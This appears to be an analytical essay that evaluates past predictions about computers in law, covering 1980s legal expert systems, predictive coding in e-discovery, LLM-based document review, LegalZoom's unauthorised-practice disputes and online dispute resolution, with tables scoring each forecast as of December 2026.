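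Finally, Leith blames the funders. He says academics fitted their proposals to the money on offer, colleagues treated criticism as disloyalty, and law schools that taught law as a set of agreed rules did little to challenge the programmers. His account fits the period, though it omits Kowalski's complaint that the Alvey programme favoured other methods.

Leith's account is partisan. He began a doctorate on the subject in about 1981, and his examiners, one of whom admired Prolog, made him revise it because he had dismissed logic programming in a page or two. The extra work became the 1986 article. He concedes that its tone was perhaps "less measured" than it could have been. He later gave up technical research, partly because funders would pay only for a method he thought had failed.

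His evidence on CASE and on unused systems does not depend on this dispute, but some of his larger claims go too far. He writes that Alvey and its support for expert systems "effectively killed off any other approach" to computers in law, yet commercial legal databases grew rapidly in the same years. In 2010 he listed natural language processing among the Alvey fields that had not become central to computing, but it has since produced the large language models that many lawyers now use. He was right about the expert systems of the 1980s but, like the sceptics about email, was too ready to judge a field by its state at the time.

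Kowalski answered the 1986 article in *The Guardian* the following year, and Sergot later rejected most of its criticisms. Kowalski and Sergot addressed the substance of those criticisms in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). They thought that a program with one fixed reading of a text could help with routine administration, but that testing proposed laws and advising citizens called for programs that could hold several conflicting readings at once. They thus accepted that the meaning of a statute is often contested, but not that the method is useless.

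By 2001 Kowalski had conceded about logic programming in general that "we failed to live up to some of our most ambitious promises." He thought that if it had been as good as its supporters believed, it would have taken Java's place as one of the most widely used programming languages. But in 2020 he still counted the legal work among his proudest achievements.

Susskind's 1986 doctoral thesis made a more modest claim, that nothing in legal theory ruled out expert systems of limited scope. He thought they would suit problems that were easy for specialists and "hopelessly difficult for non-experts". Looking back, he grants that rule-based systems made comparatively little commercial progress after the 1980s. But he thinks people who declared expert systems dead partly missed the point, because the aim was to spread scarce expertise, and online legal guidance was doing that by the mid-1990s.

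This reply defends the prediction by broadening it. If any website that explains the law counts as an expert system, the prediction could hardly have failed. Leith instead defines the term narrowly, calling the yes-or-no questions on a British health website merely a "distant relative" of an expert system. A fairer test is whether someone has written rules into a program that applies them to the user's own facts and produces an answer, as is the case with tax software but not with an online article about tax.

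### What stayed in use

Judged by use, the technique survived, mostly under other names. Sergot and Peter Hammond sold APES, the software that handled the questions and explanations in the nationality program, through a small company. According to *The Technical Contribution of Marek Sergot*, developers also used it for the pension rules of India's central government. DataLex let Australian lawyers write rules without a programmer, and several universities used its systems for teaching and demonstrations. Tyree reports that lawyers did not find it natural to put their knowledge into if-then form. One of the most successful systems he knew, measured by use, only screened clients to see whether they had a problem worth taking to an expert.

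The most common descendant of legal expert systems is the *guided interview*, a series of questions that ends in an answer or a completed form. Online legal forms use this method, as does the US tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant, which runs on Oracle software and answers taxpayers' questions.

Law firms adopted expert systems later, often through Neota Logic, a company whose software lets lawyers build question-and-answer systems. Writing on Prism Legal in January 2016, Ron Friedmann listed several large firms that had licensed the software. Littler used it for employment compliance, Norton Rose for a tool called ContractorCheck and Seyfarth for crowdfunding disclosures. Foley had signed up six clients for a system to help companies comply with anti-bribery law, and had shown it to prospective clients at more than 50 meetings. At the time, Friedmann could not name one large firm that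 had put IBM's better-known Watson into use. He had built expert systems for the company whose technology Neota later acquired, but had no financial interest in Neota.

Friedmann also explained that there were not more of them because lawyers who bill by the hour give up paid time to build one. He thought flat demand and clients taking work in-house were beginning to weaken that disincentive.

Neota's co-founder, Michael Mills, describes a much smaller ambition for expert systems than that of the 1980s. In a passage quoted in Legal Evolution's *Will expert systems disrupt the legal value chain?* (2021), he presents them as a way to answer "relatively routine legal questions at high volume and low cost". According to the article, law firms will probably never put much energy into making software. It predicts that outside suppliers will package the knowledge of individual specialists, who could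 earn money from it without working more hours.

The Imperial group had also suggested basing payroll programs directly on tax and sick-pay law. Supporters now call this general idea *rules as code*, meaning that a rule-maker publishes a version of the rules that a computer can run. Kowalski's web page, *Robert Kowalski*, presents Logical English, a restricted form of English that people can read without training and a computer can execute. Kowalski and his colleagues have used it to rewrite standard clauses that end a financial contract automatically, though he calls the language a work in progress.

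The best evidence of long use comes from outside the law. The World Health Organization and UNICEF have used Kowalski's logical rules in their annual estimates of infant vaccination since 2010. The rules determine what to believe when a government's figures conflict with a survey, and they replaced informal rules that health ministers had complained about. The two organisations decide what their rules mean, so no opposing lawyer can argue for another reading. They also need to show how they reached each figure. Unlike the magistrates and barristers of the 1980s, a tax authority answering routine questions is in a similar position, although a court can overrule it.

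| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Level | Best measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergot, 1982 | A law written in logic works as a program that interprets it | None | Capability | The nationality program applied definitions but left open terms to the user | Held in part |
| Leith, 1986 | The Imperial group misjudges how useful logic programming is in law | None | Use | No wide use by lawyers; Kowalski's concession of 2001 | Held |
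| Bainbridge, 1990 | Structured rules will improve magistrates' sentencing | None | Task change | Never left the demonstration stage | Failed |
| Susskind, 1990 | AI begins to bring substantial benefits, with law a promising area | The 1990s | Use and prices | Little commercial progress with rule-based systems, by his own later account | Failed |
| Kowalski and Sergot, 1990 | Programs with one fixed reading can help with routine administration | None | Use | The US tax assistant; compliance tools at several large firms by 2016 | Held |
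| Martin Tully of the law firm Akerman, 2015 | A planned data-law system will answer 80% of subscribers' questions | None | Capability | Share of questions answered without a lawyer | Cannot be scored: no published count |

The conclusion about routine administration is based on adoption up to 2021. Neither Friedmann nor Legal Evolution counts how many people use these systems, so their accounts cannot show how heavily law firms rely on them in 2026. They also do not measure any effect on fees or on the number of lawyers.

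## E-discovery and predictive coding

Legal expert systems needed someone to write down the rules in advance. Discovery depends on judging whether an email matters to a lawsuit, which lawyers do all the time but find hard to put into rules. The first software for discovery used the same kind of word search that Lexis offered for case law, and it did badly in the first careful test on lawsuit documents.

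### What the lawyers thought they had found

In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested an IBM search program called STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that lawyers were using to defend a company in a large lawsuit. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information and said in advance that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Two paralegals who knew the case and the software turned the requests into searches, and revised each search until the lawyer who made the request stated in writing that the results were good enough.

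To estimate what the searches had missed, the researchers drew random samples from parts of the collection likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests scored, the searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. This is an upper limit, because the samples covered only part of the collection.

Researchers call this share *recall*. *Precision*, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, averaged 79%. Lawyers can judge precision from the search results but not recall, so with precision that high, nothing seemed wrong.

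The searches failed because people describe the same thing in different words. In one request about an accident, people who wanted to blame someone called it an accident, while those who might have been at fault wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting about it opened by saying that everyone knew why they were there. The researchers spent a 40-hour week tracing one device through the files under five different names, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

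Longer queries missed more of the relevant documents. A query requiring several words finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of every word and the document contains them all. If both chances are 70% for each word, a five-word query finds 0.7^10, or less than 3%, of the relevant documents. But the paralegals had to add words, because a single common term could return more than 10,000 documents.

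Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on text search, objected that the searchers could have found more by accepting lower precision, either with broader queries or by having the computer rank the results. Blair and Maron had already answered part of this by comparing a search system to a combination lock whose maker leaves the buyer to work out the combination. Salton's point about ranking was better, although STAIRS could rank only sets of 200 documents or fewer. Later software learned from the lawyers' decisions how to rank the whole collection.

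### How predictive coding works

Predictive coding, also called technology-assisted review, finds relevant documents in roughly the way an email program finds spam. Lawyers supply examples, and the software identifies what they have in common.

1. Lawyers who know the case read a first batch of documents, the *seed set*, and mark each one relevant or not relevant. They choose the batch at random, by keyword search, or both.
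2. The software calculates which words and phrases are commoner in the relevant documents and gives each a weight.
3. Using those weights, it scores every unread document and ranks the collection from most to least likely to be relevant.
4. The lawyers read another batch, usually from the top of the ranking or from the borderline. The software recalculates its weights with the new decisions and ranks the documents again. This step repeats many times.
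5. When new batches contain few relevant documents, the lawyers choose a cut-off score.
6. They read a random sample from below the cut-off to estimate how much they would miss. If the estimate is too high, they go back to step 4.

With predictive coding, lawyers don't have to guess in advance that a witness would write "difficulty" for "accident". Once they have marked a few such documents relevant, the software gives higher scores to documents that share other words with them. It can still miss a group of relevant documents that are unlike any the lawyers have read.

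Suppose that 500 of a company's 10,000 emails are relevant. The software marks 600 emails, 400 of them relevant. Recall is 400 out of 500, or 80%, and precision is 400 out of 600, or 67%. With a lower cut-off, the software might mark 1,000 emails, 450 of them relevant. Recall would rise to 90%, but precision would fall to 45%, and the lawyers would have 400 more emails to check. A program that marked nothing would classify 95% of the emails correctly but have a recall of zero, so overall accuracy is a poor measure for this purpose.

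In a real case nobody would know that 500 emails were relevant, so the lawyers might read a sample of 940 of the 9,400 unmarked emails. If ten of those are relevant, they estimate that the software missed about 100, which gives a recall of 80%. But chance could easily have produced five or eighteen instead of ten, so the true recall could be between about 70% and 90%. A larger sample narrows the range but takes more hours to read. Deciding to stop is a legal judgement as well as a statistical one, because US federal rules require a reasonable inquiry whose cost is proportionate to the case.

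### The 2009 test on Enron's email

Many lawyers accepted that software was cheaper but assumed that a person reading every document would do better. Maura Grossman, a lawyer at a large New York firm, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, set out to disprove this in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011).

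An earlier study had already given reason to doubt human review as a standard. Herbert Roitblat and two colleagues asked two professional teams to re-read 5,000 documents from a Justice Department review of the merger between Verizon and MCI. Of the documents that at least one team marked relevant, the two teams agreed on only 28%.

Grossman and Cormack used results from TREC, a series of public tests of search technology run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2009 legal exercise used 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Lawyers wrote an imaginary complaint and seven requests for documents. Eleven teams took part, using any mix of software and people. Grossman and Cormack compared two of the teams, Waterloo and the San Francisco company H5, with human reviewers on the five requests those teams handled. The reviewers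 were mostly law students on two requests and lawyers at professional review companies on the other three.

| Request | Team | Recall, team | Recall, human reviewers | Precision, team | Precision, human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Waterloo | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under one accounting rule | Waterloo | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
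| Destroying or keeping documents | H5 | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | Waterloo | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The Waterloo team first searched the collection and judged about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each. They used those decisions to train software that Cormack's group had built to filter spam, then judged about 50,000 more documents in ranked order, at three seconds each. For each request, they read about 14,400 documents, or 1.7% of the collection, and spent about 30 hours. Reading the whole collection once at 22 seconds a document would have taken about 5,100 hours.

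H5's staff defined relevance in detail and then wrote many narrow queries, each meant to catch a few documents with almost no mistakes. This method was closer to the hand-written rules of the expert systems than to predictive coding. H5 would not disclose how many hours it spent.

The difference in average precision was highly statistically significant, but the 17-percentage-point difference in average recall was not significant. On individual requests, the teams had significantly better precision on four and significantly better recall on two. There was no real difference on the football request. The human reviewers never did significantly better on any measure.

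The reviewers' precision was very low mostly because relevant documents were rare, rather than because the reviewers were careless. The figures for the first request imply about 2,500 relevant documents among 836,000. A reviewer who wrongly marked just over 4% of the irrelevant documents as relevant would produce about 36,000 false positives, bringing precision down to 5%.

Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected on two of the requests. They judged 65% of the rejections to be plain errors and only 4% to be debatable. One of the plain errors was rejecting an email that asked a colleague to pay $80 for fantasy football.

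The study has several weaknesses. Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams they thought most likely to beat human reviewers. They corrected the statistics for choosing from eleven teams, and the precision result held up easily, but the comparison shows what the best processes could do rather than what a typical product did. Cormack was also assessing his own team's work, and he and Grossman both helped run the TREC legal exercise. The human reviewers read samples of about 7,000 documents per request, and Grossman and Cormack estimated the results of a full review from these samples.

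The reference answers are also open to question. The human reviewers' decisions were treated as correct unless a team appealed, in which case a senior lawyer decided. This favoured the reviewers, because any mistakes the teams didn't contest were scored as correct. But the teams could ask the same lawyer what counted as relevant while they worked. Grossman and Cormack reply that the reviewers had more detailed written guidance. These effects could plausibly explain the gap in recall, but are unlikely to explain the 53-point gap in precision. The cautious conclusion is that teams using software and a good process found at least as much as people reading everything, while reading about a fiftieth as much.

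### One lawyer for 500

In *Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software* (*The New York Times*, March 2011), John Markoff wrote that software could now analyse documents "in a fraction of the time for a fraction of the cost". In 1978, studios involved in an antitrust case against the broadcaster CBS paid more than $2.2 million to have six million documents examined. In January 2011, the Californian company Blackstone Discovery helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000. The linguist Mark Liberman quotes these figures in Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011).

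Markoff also reported the forecast that people remember, from Mike Lynch, founder of the British software company Autonomy. Lynch estimated that the move from manual to electronic discovery would let one lawyer do work that had once required 500. He also thought that law would probably employ fewer people in the United States. Autonomy sold e-discovery software, so Lynch had a commercial reason to give a high estimate.

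The ratio of one to 500 was technically possible in a very large case but not in an ordinary one, because the reading needed to train and check the software grows much more slowly than the collection. In the 2009 test, people read between one document in 24 and one in 191, depending on the request. In the 2008 test, H5 read 7,992 documents from a collection of 6.9 million, or one in 860, and still reached a recall of 62% and a precision of 81%. Waterloo's smallest effort was 4,369 documents, which would have saved little reading in a case with 5,000.

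The word "e-discovery" also made the forecast harder to test because, as Dave Lewis pointed out in a comment under Liberman's post, it does not refer to any particular kind of software. Lynch compared e-discovery with people reading paper, and much of the saving since then came from keyword searches and removing duplicates, not from predictive coding.

### The courts say yes

Lewis added that in 2011 the technology was far ahead of the law, and that everyone was "somewhat nervously waiting for judicial guidance". That guidance came in February 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination suit against an advertising group with about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted predictive coding in principle but disagreed over the method. Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, ruled that predictive coding was acceptable in appropriate cases, the first such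 approval by an American court. The plan called for up to seven rounds of training and a final check on a random sample of 2,399 documents. Peck had commented on a draft of Grossman and Cormack's article, and he cited the published version in his ruling.

Two months later a Virginia state court, in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, let a party use predictive coding over its opponents' objections. In March 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck called it settled law that courts would let a party use the method if it wanted to. England's High Court approved predictive coding in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* in February 2016.

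These decisions allowed lawyers to use predictive coding but did not require it, so those who preferred keyword search could keep using it. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the plaintiff wanted the city to use predictive coding instead of keyword search. Judge Peck thought predictive coding would probably be the better tool, but he refused to force it on the city because the party handing over documents is normally best placed to choose its own method.

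### Who uses it

Doug Austin's trade blog eDiscovery Today surveys its readers every winter. The figures for predictive coding have moved slowly.

| Edition | Use it in most or all cases | Use it in few or no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 27% (half or more of cases) | 27% |
| 2024 | 30.1% | 27.8% |
| 2025 | 30.8% | nearly 25% |
| 2026 | 34.4% | 26.9% |

The 2022 figures come from *State of the E-Discovery Industry*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. The next two rows come from eDiscovery Today (2024) and Today's General Counsel's *Insights from eDiscovery Today's State of the Industry Report* (2025), which lists 551 respondents. The latest figures come from eDiscovery Today's *2026 State of the Industry Report Is Out* (2026), which lists 559.

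Even these modest numbers probably overstate the use of predictive coding, because people who read a blog about e-discovery are keener on the technology than most litigators. Of the 2026 respondents, 37% worked for companies that sell software or services and 30% for law firms. A reasonable estimate is that well under a third of litigators routinely use predictive coding fourteen years after *Da Silva Moore*. As far as use is concerned, Lynch's forecast was only partly right.

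The work changed more than these figures suggest, because nearly everyone now searches and sorts documents on a screen. In WGBH's *From Post-it Notes to Algorithms* (2017), Shannon Capone Kirk, who runs the e-discovery practice at the Boston firm Ropes & Gray, described spending weeks in the late 1990s going through boxes of paper in warehouses and conference rooms, marking relevant pages with Post-it notes.

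### Why the savings did not show up

Markoff's two examples work out to about 37 cents a document in 1978 and less than 7 cents in 2011, not adjusted for inflation. At the 2011 price, reviewing five and a half times as many documents would cost about as much as before.

Companies did start to keep far more data. Discovery now covers phones and workplace chat as well as email. In the 2026 survey, 38.0% of respondents collected data from mobile devices in most or all cases, and 42.5% did so from applications such as Slack and Teams. ComplexDiscovery's *Confidence cools, commitment holds* (2026) describes another survey from that year, in which over half of respondents named the types and volume of data as their defining challenge. Spending on e-discovery has grown too. Reed Smith cites an industry of more than $13 billion, while Moini puts it at just over $2 billion in 2021. The estimates probably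 differ in whether they count services as well as software. Neither figure is evidence that clients now pay little for discovery.

Software also had to compete with cheap labor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that both lawyers and paralegals were affected by cost-cutting after the financial crisis and by legal process outsourcing, which moves legal work to cheaper countries. In the United States, law graduates who couldn't find permanent jobs reviewed documents by the hour. One of Liberman's readers in Washington described an "army" of them at $50 an hour without benefits. A client paying that rate saves much less by switching to software than one paying for a large firm's associates.

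Law firms had little reason to adopt the software quickly, because they can bill clients for hours spent on review but must explain the expense of software. Brett Burney of the software company Nextpoint, quoted in *A Reflection on eDiscovery Today's 2026 State of the Industry Report* (Fong, 2026), says lawyers often write off e-discovery costs they could properly have charged, perhaps because they do not understand the costs well enough to explain them to clients.

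Fear of challenge also mattered. A lawyer must sign a certificate that the response to a discovery request followed a reasonable inquiry. If opponents attack a review done with software, the lawyer has to defend sampling and error rates before a judge. Grossman and Cormack quote two lawyers who in 2008 described lawyers' reluctance to use any methods except those they thought most defensible, even when an honest assessment of cost or quality did not support them. People who read every document could miss three-quarters of the relevant ones without anyone noticing. The professionals missed that share when looking for documents about Enron's financial forecasts.

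*Da Silva Moore* should have reduced this fear, and by 2015 it had little legal basis in New York. But use rose only slowly in the years the surveys cover, so fear of the courts cannot be the whole explanation. The size of cases probably matters more, because software saves little in small ones. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the federal court in western Texas, also quoted by Fong, points out that most cases do not involve the sums people have in mind when they talk about e-discovery.

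### Did paralegal jobs grow?

In *The Automation Paradox* (*The Atlantic*, 2016), the economist James Bessen reached the opposite conclusion to Lynch, using e-discovery software as an example of automation that did not destroy jobs. The software had become a billion-dollar business since the late 1990s, yet jobs for paralegals and legal support workers had grown by more than 50,000 since 2000, faster than the labour force. Companies selling legal software, including Moini's, still repeat the argument.

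Paralegal jobs did grow faster than jobs overall. The bureau's figures show 175,900 paralegals in 1999 and 246,800 in 2009, a rise of 40%, while all jobs rose by 10.5%. A second series, which includes the self-employed, shows a rise of 13.7% between 2008 and 2018, about twice the rate for all jobs.

The timing weakens Bessen's argument, though, because the fast growth came in the years of keyword search, before any American court had approved predictive coding. The 40% rise is therefore not evidence about predictive coding. In the decade when software that could replace reading arrived, growth fell to half of the 26.3% that the bureau had projected. This does not prove that the software eliminated jobs, since the decade began with the financial crisis and growth slowed across the whole economy.

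Paralegals may also be the wrong people to count. Contract lawyers did much of the reading, and the bureau does not count them separately from other lawyers. If software replaced thousands of temporary reviewers while law firms hired more lawyers for other work, the total could still rise. Bessen himself found in a longer paper, *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), that occupations that use computers grow faster but take work from other occupations, a loss that a count of paralegals would miss.

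Document review was also a small part of lawyers' work, so even automating all of it could have changed total employment only slightly. The bureau's economists did not regard technology as a major influence on legal employment in either direction. The number of paralegals rose mainly for other reasons, so Bessen's example shows that the software did not cause a collapse in jobs, but it does not show that the software created any.

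Forecasts in the other direction were no more accurate. An Associated Press analysis in the early 2010s concluded that technology was taking over much of paralegals' work, according to ABA Journal's *Paralegal jobs being overtaken by technology, analysis reports*. Two years earlier, the bureau had projected 18% growth to 2020. Legal employment had dipped by the time of the analysis, and LPE Project's *Techno-utopian, Cyclical, Political* describes the debate over whether the fall was permanent or due to the recession. Liberman had blamed the recession in March 2011 and given e-discovery "at best a minor role", and later figures support him.

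It is less clear whether they will continue to do so. In 2026 Moini quoted a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that paralegal jobs would grow 14% between 2022 and 2032, but by then the bureau had replaced it with a forecast of almost no growth.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Level | Best measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch, 2011 | One lawyer does the discovery work of 500 | None | Capability | People read one document in 24 to one in 860 in the TREC tests | Held in part |
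| Lynch, 2011 | The same, as ordinary practice | None | Use and task change | 34.4% of survey respondents use predictive coding in most cases | Held in part |
| Lynch, 2011 | Law employs fewer people in the US | None | Jobs | Lawyers' jobs rose from 759,200 in 2008 to 864,800 in 2024 | Failed |
| Tom Mitchell, computer scientist, quoted by Markoff, 2011 | Computers come to understand "quite a bit about language" | About 2021 | Capability | Language models could summarise texts and answer questions by 2020 | Held |
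| Associated Press, early 2010s | Technology is replacing paralegals | None | Jobs | Paralegals' jobs rose from 301,500 in 2008 to 376,200 in 2024 | Failed |

### Review by language model

Review with a large language model needs no seed set. A lawyer writes instructions describing the case, the people involved and what counts as relevant, much as a supervisor would brief a team of contract lawyers. The model then returns a decision on each document, usually with a short reason and the supporting passage. The lawyers test the instructions on a few hundred documents, rewrite them where the answers are wrong, and run the model on the rest. They still need a random sample to estimate recall, which they calculate the same way as for predictive coding.

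Generative AI removes much of the fixed cost that made predictive coding pointless in small cases. But a small change in the instructions can change thousands of decisions, and a model can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer. In a Deloitte survey, 93% of senior legal leaders were concerned about ethical and privacy risks from generative AI in e-discovery, and 92% about invented content. Only 6% were mainly worried about whether courts would accept the results. Yet respondents to eDiscovery Today's 2026 survey listed defensibility and the lack of case law among the main obstacles, along with cultural resistance and poor understanding of the technology. No ruling on generative AI in e-discovery has yet been as influential as *Da Silva Moore*.

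Generative AI has spread faster in e-discovery than predictive coding did. The share of respondents to eDiscovery Today's survey who use generative AI in most or all of their cases rose from 12.3% in the 2025 edition to 17.7% in 2026, about three years after ChatGPT appeared. Predictive coding took 14 years from its first court approval to reach 34.4%.

But the comparison favours generative AI, because its figure covers any use in a case, while predictive coding does only one job. Fong reports that 66.2% of respondents had applied generative AI to document review in real projects, and almost as many to summarising documents. Someone who has a chatbot summarise witness testimony in every case, but never uses it for review, counts among the 17.7%. Use of predictive coding also kept growing in the same year, by 3.6 percentage points, so language models have not yet displaced it.

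In the same surveys, 23.9% of respondents in January 2024 expected generative AI to transform e-discovery that year. Two years later, only 23.3% thought it had already done so, and even that was more than the share using it in most of their cases. Austin suggested that hype might explain the difference between perceived transformation and use. The 2024 forecast was wrong about ordinary practice by the end of that year. In the 2026 edition, 37.4% expected the transformation to happen during 2026, and more than a third expected pressure on prices to be the year's main business trend.

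## Legal forms, online courts and consumer "robot lawyers"

Companies sold predictive coding to lawyers, who could decide whether to use it. Online forms and online courts serve people with a legal problem directly, and their supporters expected many of those people to manage without a lawyer.

Two American law professors, McGinnis and Pearce (2014), made the broadest version of this prediction. They argued in *The Great Disruption* that machines would erode lawyers' monopoly on legal services and that "bar regulation cannot stop them". They expected computers to produce first drafts of most business documents within 10 to 15 years, or by 2024 to 2029. They predicted that lawyers who write routine wills and contracts would suffer, while star lawyers, courtroom advocates and specialists in new legislation would do well. McGinnis added in Law & Liberty's *Machines are Coming to Law (and it's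 a Good Thing)* that software would soon bring ordinary people a quality of service they could not previously afford.

Part of McGinnis and Pearce's evidence was the growth of computing power. Power that doubles every two years grows more than thirtyfold in a decade, so they thought software would learn difficult legal tasks in less time than it had taken to learn easy ones. The rest was the money in legal technology, including about $8 billion a year spent on computerised legal research and $3.6 billion on e-discovery in 2010. Among companies selling to the public, Rocket Lawyer had 70,000 users a day and backing from Google's investment arm. LegalZoom, the largest, had served two million customers in its first ten years and took in $156 million in 2011. That year it set up more than a fifth of California's new limited liability companies (LLCs), a common legal form for small businesses.

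These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because law firms and their large clients bought nearly all the research and e-discovery tools. Those billions are evidence that lawyers used machines, not that they lost work to them. Only the online forms bypassed lawyers, and they earned far less. A reply on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2014) accepted that lawyers doing routine work were in trouble but argued that the professors were too optimistic about how soon machines would take over legal research.

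### How LegalZoom makes a document

LegalZoom opened in 2001. Its basic product is a guided interview, the question-and-answer format that descends from expert systems. A customer who wants a will goes through roughly these steps:

1. The website asks questions, and each answer decides which question comes next. Someone with young children has to name a guardian, for example, and someone without children never sees that question.
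2. The software puts the answers into a template and adds or removes whole clauses to match them.
3. An employee checks the result for spelling mistakes, inconsistencies and formatting.
4. LegalZoom prints the will and ships it to the customer to sign.

No one considered whether the customer had picked the right document or given sensible answers, as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield pointed out in *Gillian Hadfield on Evidence-based Regulation for Law* (Truth on the Market, 2011). A will that follows the customer's instructions perfectly can still be a bad one.

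### The disputes over unauthorised practice

In January 1999 a federal court in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that drafted wills and leases, because it tailored documents to the user. For instance, the user's answer to a question about subletting determined whether the lease had a subletting clause. Within months the Texas legislature exempted such software, and an appeals court then threw out the ban.

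LegalZoom's most serious case was a class action by customers in Missouri. LegalZoom argued that it did by computer only what Missouri had allowed on paper since 1978, when the state's supreme court ruled that selling blank legal forms was lawful. It said that the customer created the document and the software merely put the answers in place. The federal judge disagreed in August 2011. According to *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice* (2011), on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge saw "little or no difference" between the website and a lawyer who interviews a client and then writes the document. The judge left LegalZoom's exact role for a jury to decide, but the company settled before a jury could do so.

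According to JD Journal, LegalZoom settled three such cases in 2011 for $5.4 million, a sum that could rise to $16 million. These amounts were between 3% and 10% of one year's revenue. North Carolina's state bar had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, and LegalZoom sued the bar in 2011, a case discussed in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against LegalZoom* (2019). They settled in 2015, and the state then wrote the conditions for document websites into law.

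McGinnis and Pearce were right that unauthorised practice rules would not stop software from drafting documents. They quote the law professor Benjamin Barton, who thought LegalZoom's best protection was its size, because courts would be less likely to rule against a company that was large and ordinary. Lawsuits over unauthorised practice helped to bankrupt a smaller company, We the People, which sold legal forms through franchised shops. McGinnis and Pearce noticed that the serious challenges all concerned services that combined people with software.

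The rules did cause harm that doesn't show up in lawsuits. A company that offers only forms is fairly safe from legal challenge, but it loses that safety if its staff tell customers which form they need. LegalZoom therefore had a strong reason to leave out the advice that inexperienced customers need most.

### Did LegalZoom take clients from lawyers?

LegalZoom filed to go public in 2012 but shelved the plan that summer. Its chief executive, John Suh, blamed worsening markets, according to ABA Journal's *LegalZoom withdraws IPO plans*, and later said that a company launching unproven products was better off private. In January 2014 the European investment firm Permira completed its purchase of more than $200 million of LegalZoom's shares. LegalZoom listed on the Nasdaq in June 2021 at $28 a share.

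LegalZoom (2026) reported revenue of $756.0 million for 2025, almost five times the 2011 figure, but only $15.4 million in profit. Almost two-thirds of the revenue came from subscriptions, which cover continuing services such as compliance filings. In its 2021 IPO filing, the company claimed to have formed 10% of all new LLCs and 5% of new corporations in the United States in 2020, according to Renaissance Capital's *Legal solutions provider LegalZoom.com refiles for a $100 million IPO* (2021).

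LegalZoom took work from a lawyer only if the owner of one of those businesses would otherwise have hired one. The owner might instead have filed the papers with the state unaided, or not formed a company at all. A commentator in Bloomberg Law thought that LegalZoom was not really competing with private lawyers at first, because it began with their least profitable work. That is plausible, and it would explain why lawyers put up little early resistance, but LegalZoom's sales figures cannot confirm it.

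Public records could show whether LegalZoom took clients from lawyers. States keep the documents that create each company, and these usually name whoever filed them. A researcher could count the LLCs that lawyers set up each year before and after 2001, and compare states where LegalZoom grew quickly with states where it grew slowly. If lawyers' filings fell as LegalZoom's rose, LegalZoom took their clients. If lawyers' filings held steady while the total climbed, most of LegalZoom's customers were new or had previously done the paperwork themselves. The comparison would have to allow for tax changes, which also affect how many people form companies.

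Gallup found that 51% of American adults had a will in 2005 and 46% in 2021. These surveys are only a rough check on the effect of online forms, but the share should have risen if the forms had brought wills to many people who would otherwise have had none. Either most of LegalZoom's will customers would have gone to a lawyer instead, or there were too few of them to show up in a national poll. The figures don't support McGinnis's hope that software would soon serve people who could not afford lawyers.

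### Settling disputes online

Other projects tried to take lawyers out of disputes. The largest was eBay's dispute system. Colin Rule, who ran it from 2003 to 2011, said it handled about 60 million disputes a year and that software settled about 90% of them without an eBay employee stepping in. A buyer chose a problem from a list, such as an item that never arrived, and said how they wanted it resolved. The software passed this to the seller, suggested common solutions and let the two exchange messages. If they could not agree, eBay decided.

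Almost none of these disputes would have reached a lawyer, because few people will pay one to recover $40, so the system's success is weak evidence about technology's effect on lawyers' jobs. It does show that software can settle simple disputes in enormous numbers when its operator can also refund the buyer.

The Dutch Legal Aid Board took on a harder problem, divorce, with Rechtwijzer ("signpost to justice"), which it developed with a research institute in The Hague and Modria, a company Rule had founded. From about 2015 a divorcing couple could answer questions separately, compare their answers, and work through model agreements on children, housing and money. They could pay for a mediator if they got stuck, and a lawyer reviewed the final agreement. Rechtwijzer attracted interest from governments around the world, but it did not have enough paying couples to cover its costs, and the partners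 ended it in 2017. Some of the people behind it then started a smaller divorce service, Uitelkaar.nl.

The European Union's platform did worse. From February 2016 consumers could use it to send a complaint to an online trader, and every online trader in the EU had to link to it. But a complaint went to an approved dispute body only if the trader agreed. About 2% of complaints reached one, roughly 200 a year across the EU. The EU closed the platform in July 2025.

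British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal has operated since 2016, when it opened for disputes between owners in shared buildings. It took on small claims of up to C$5,000 in 2017 and now handles several thousand disputes a year. A free online questionnaire explains the user's rights and offers letters to send to the other side. If that fails, the user files a claim, the parties negotiate online, a case manager tries to help them settle, and a tribunal member decides if they can't. Courts enforce the decision like a court order. People normally represent themselves.

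The tribunal can act even if the other side doesn't cooperate. A neighbour who ignores the claim can lose by default, and the law generally requires these disputes to go to the tribunal before any court. eBay could put similar pressure on sellers who wanted to keep trading there. By contrast, Rechtwijzer needed both spouses to sign up in the middle of a separation, and the EU platform needed the consent of the trader the complaint was about.

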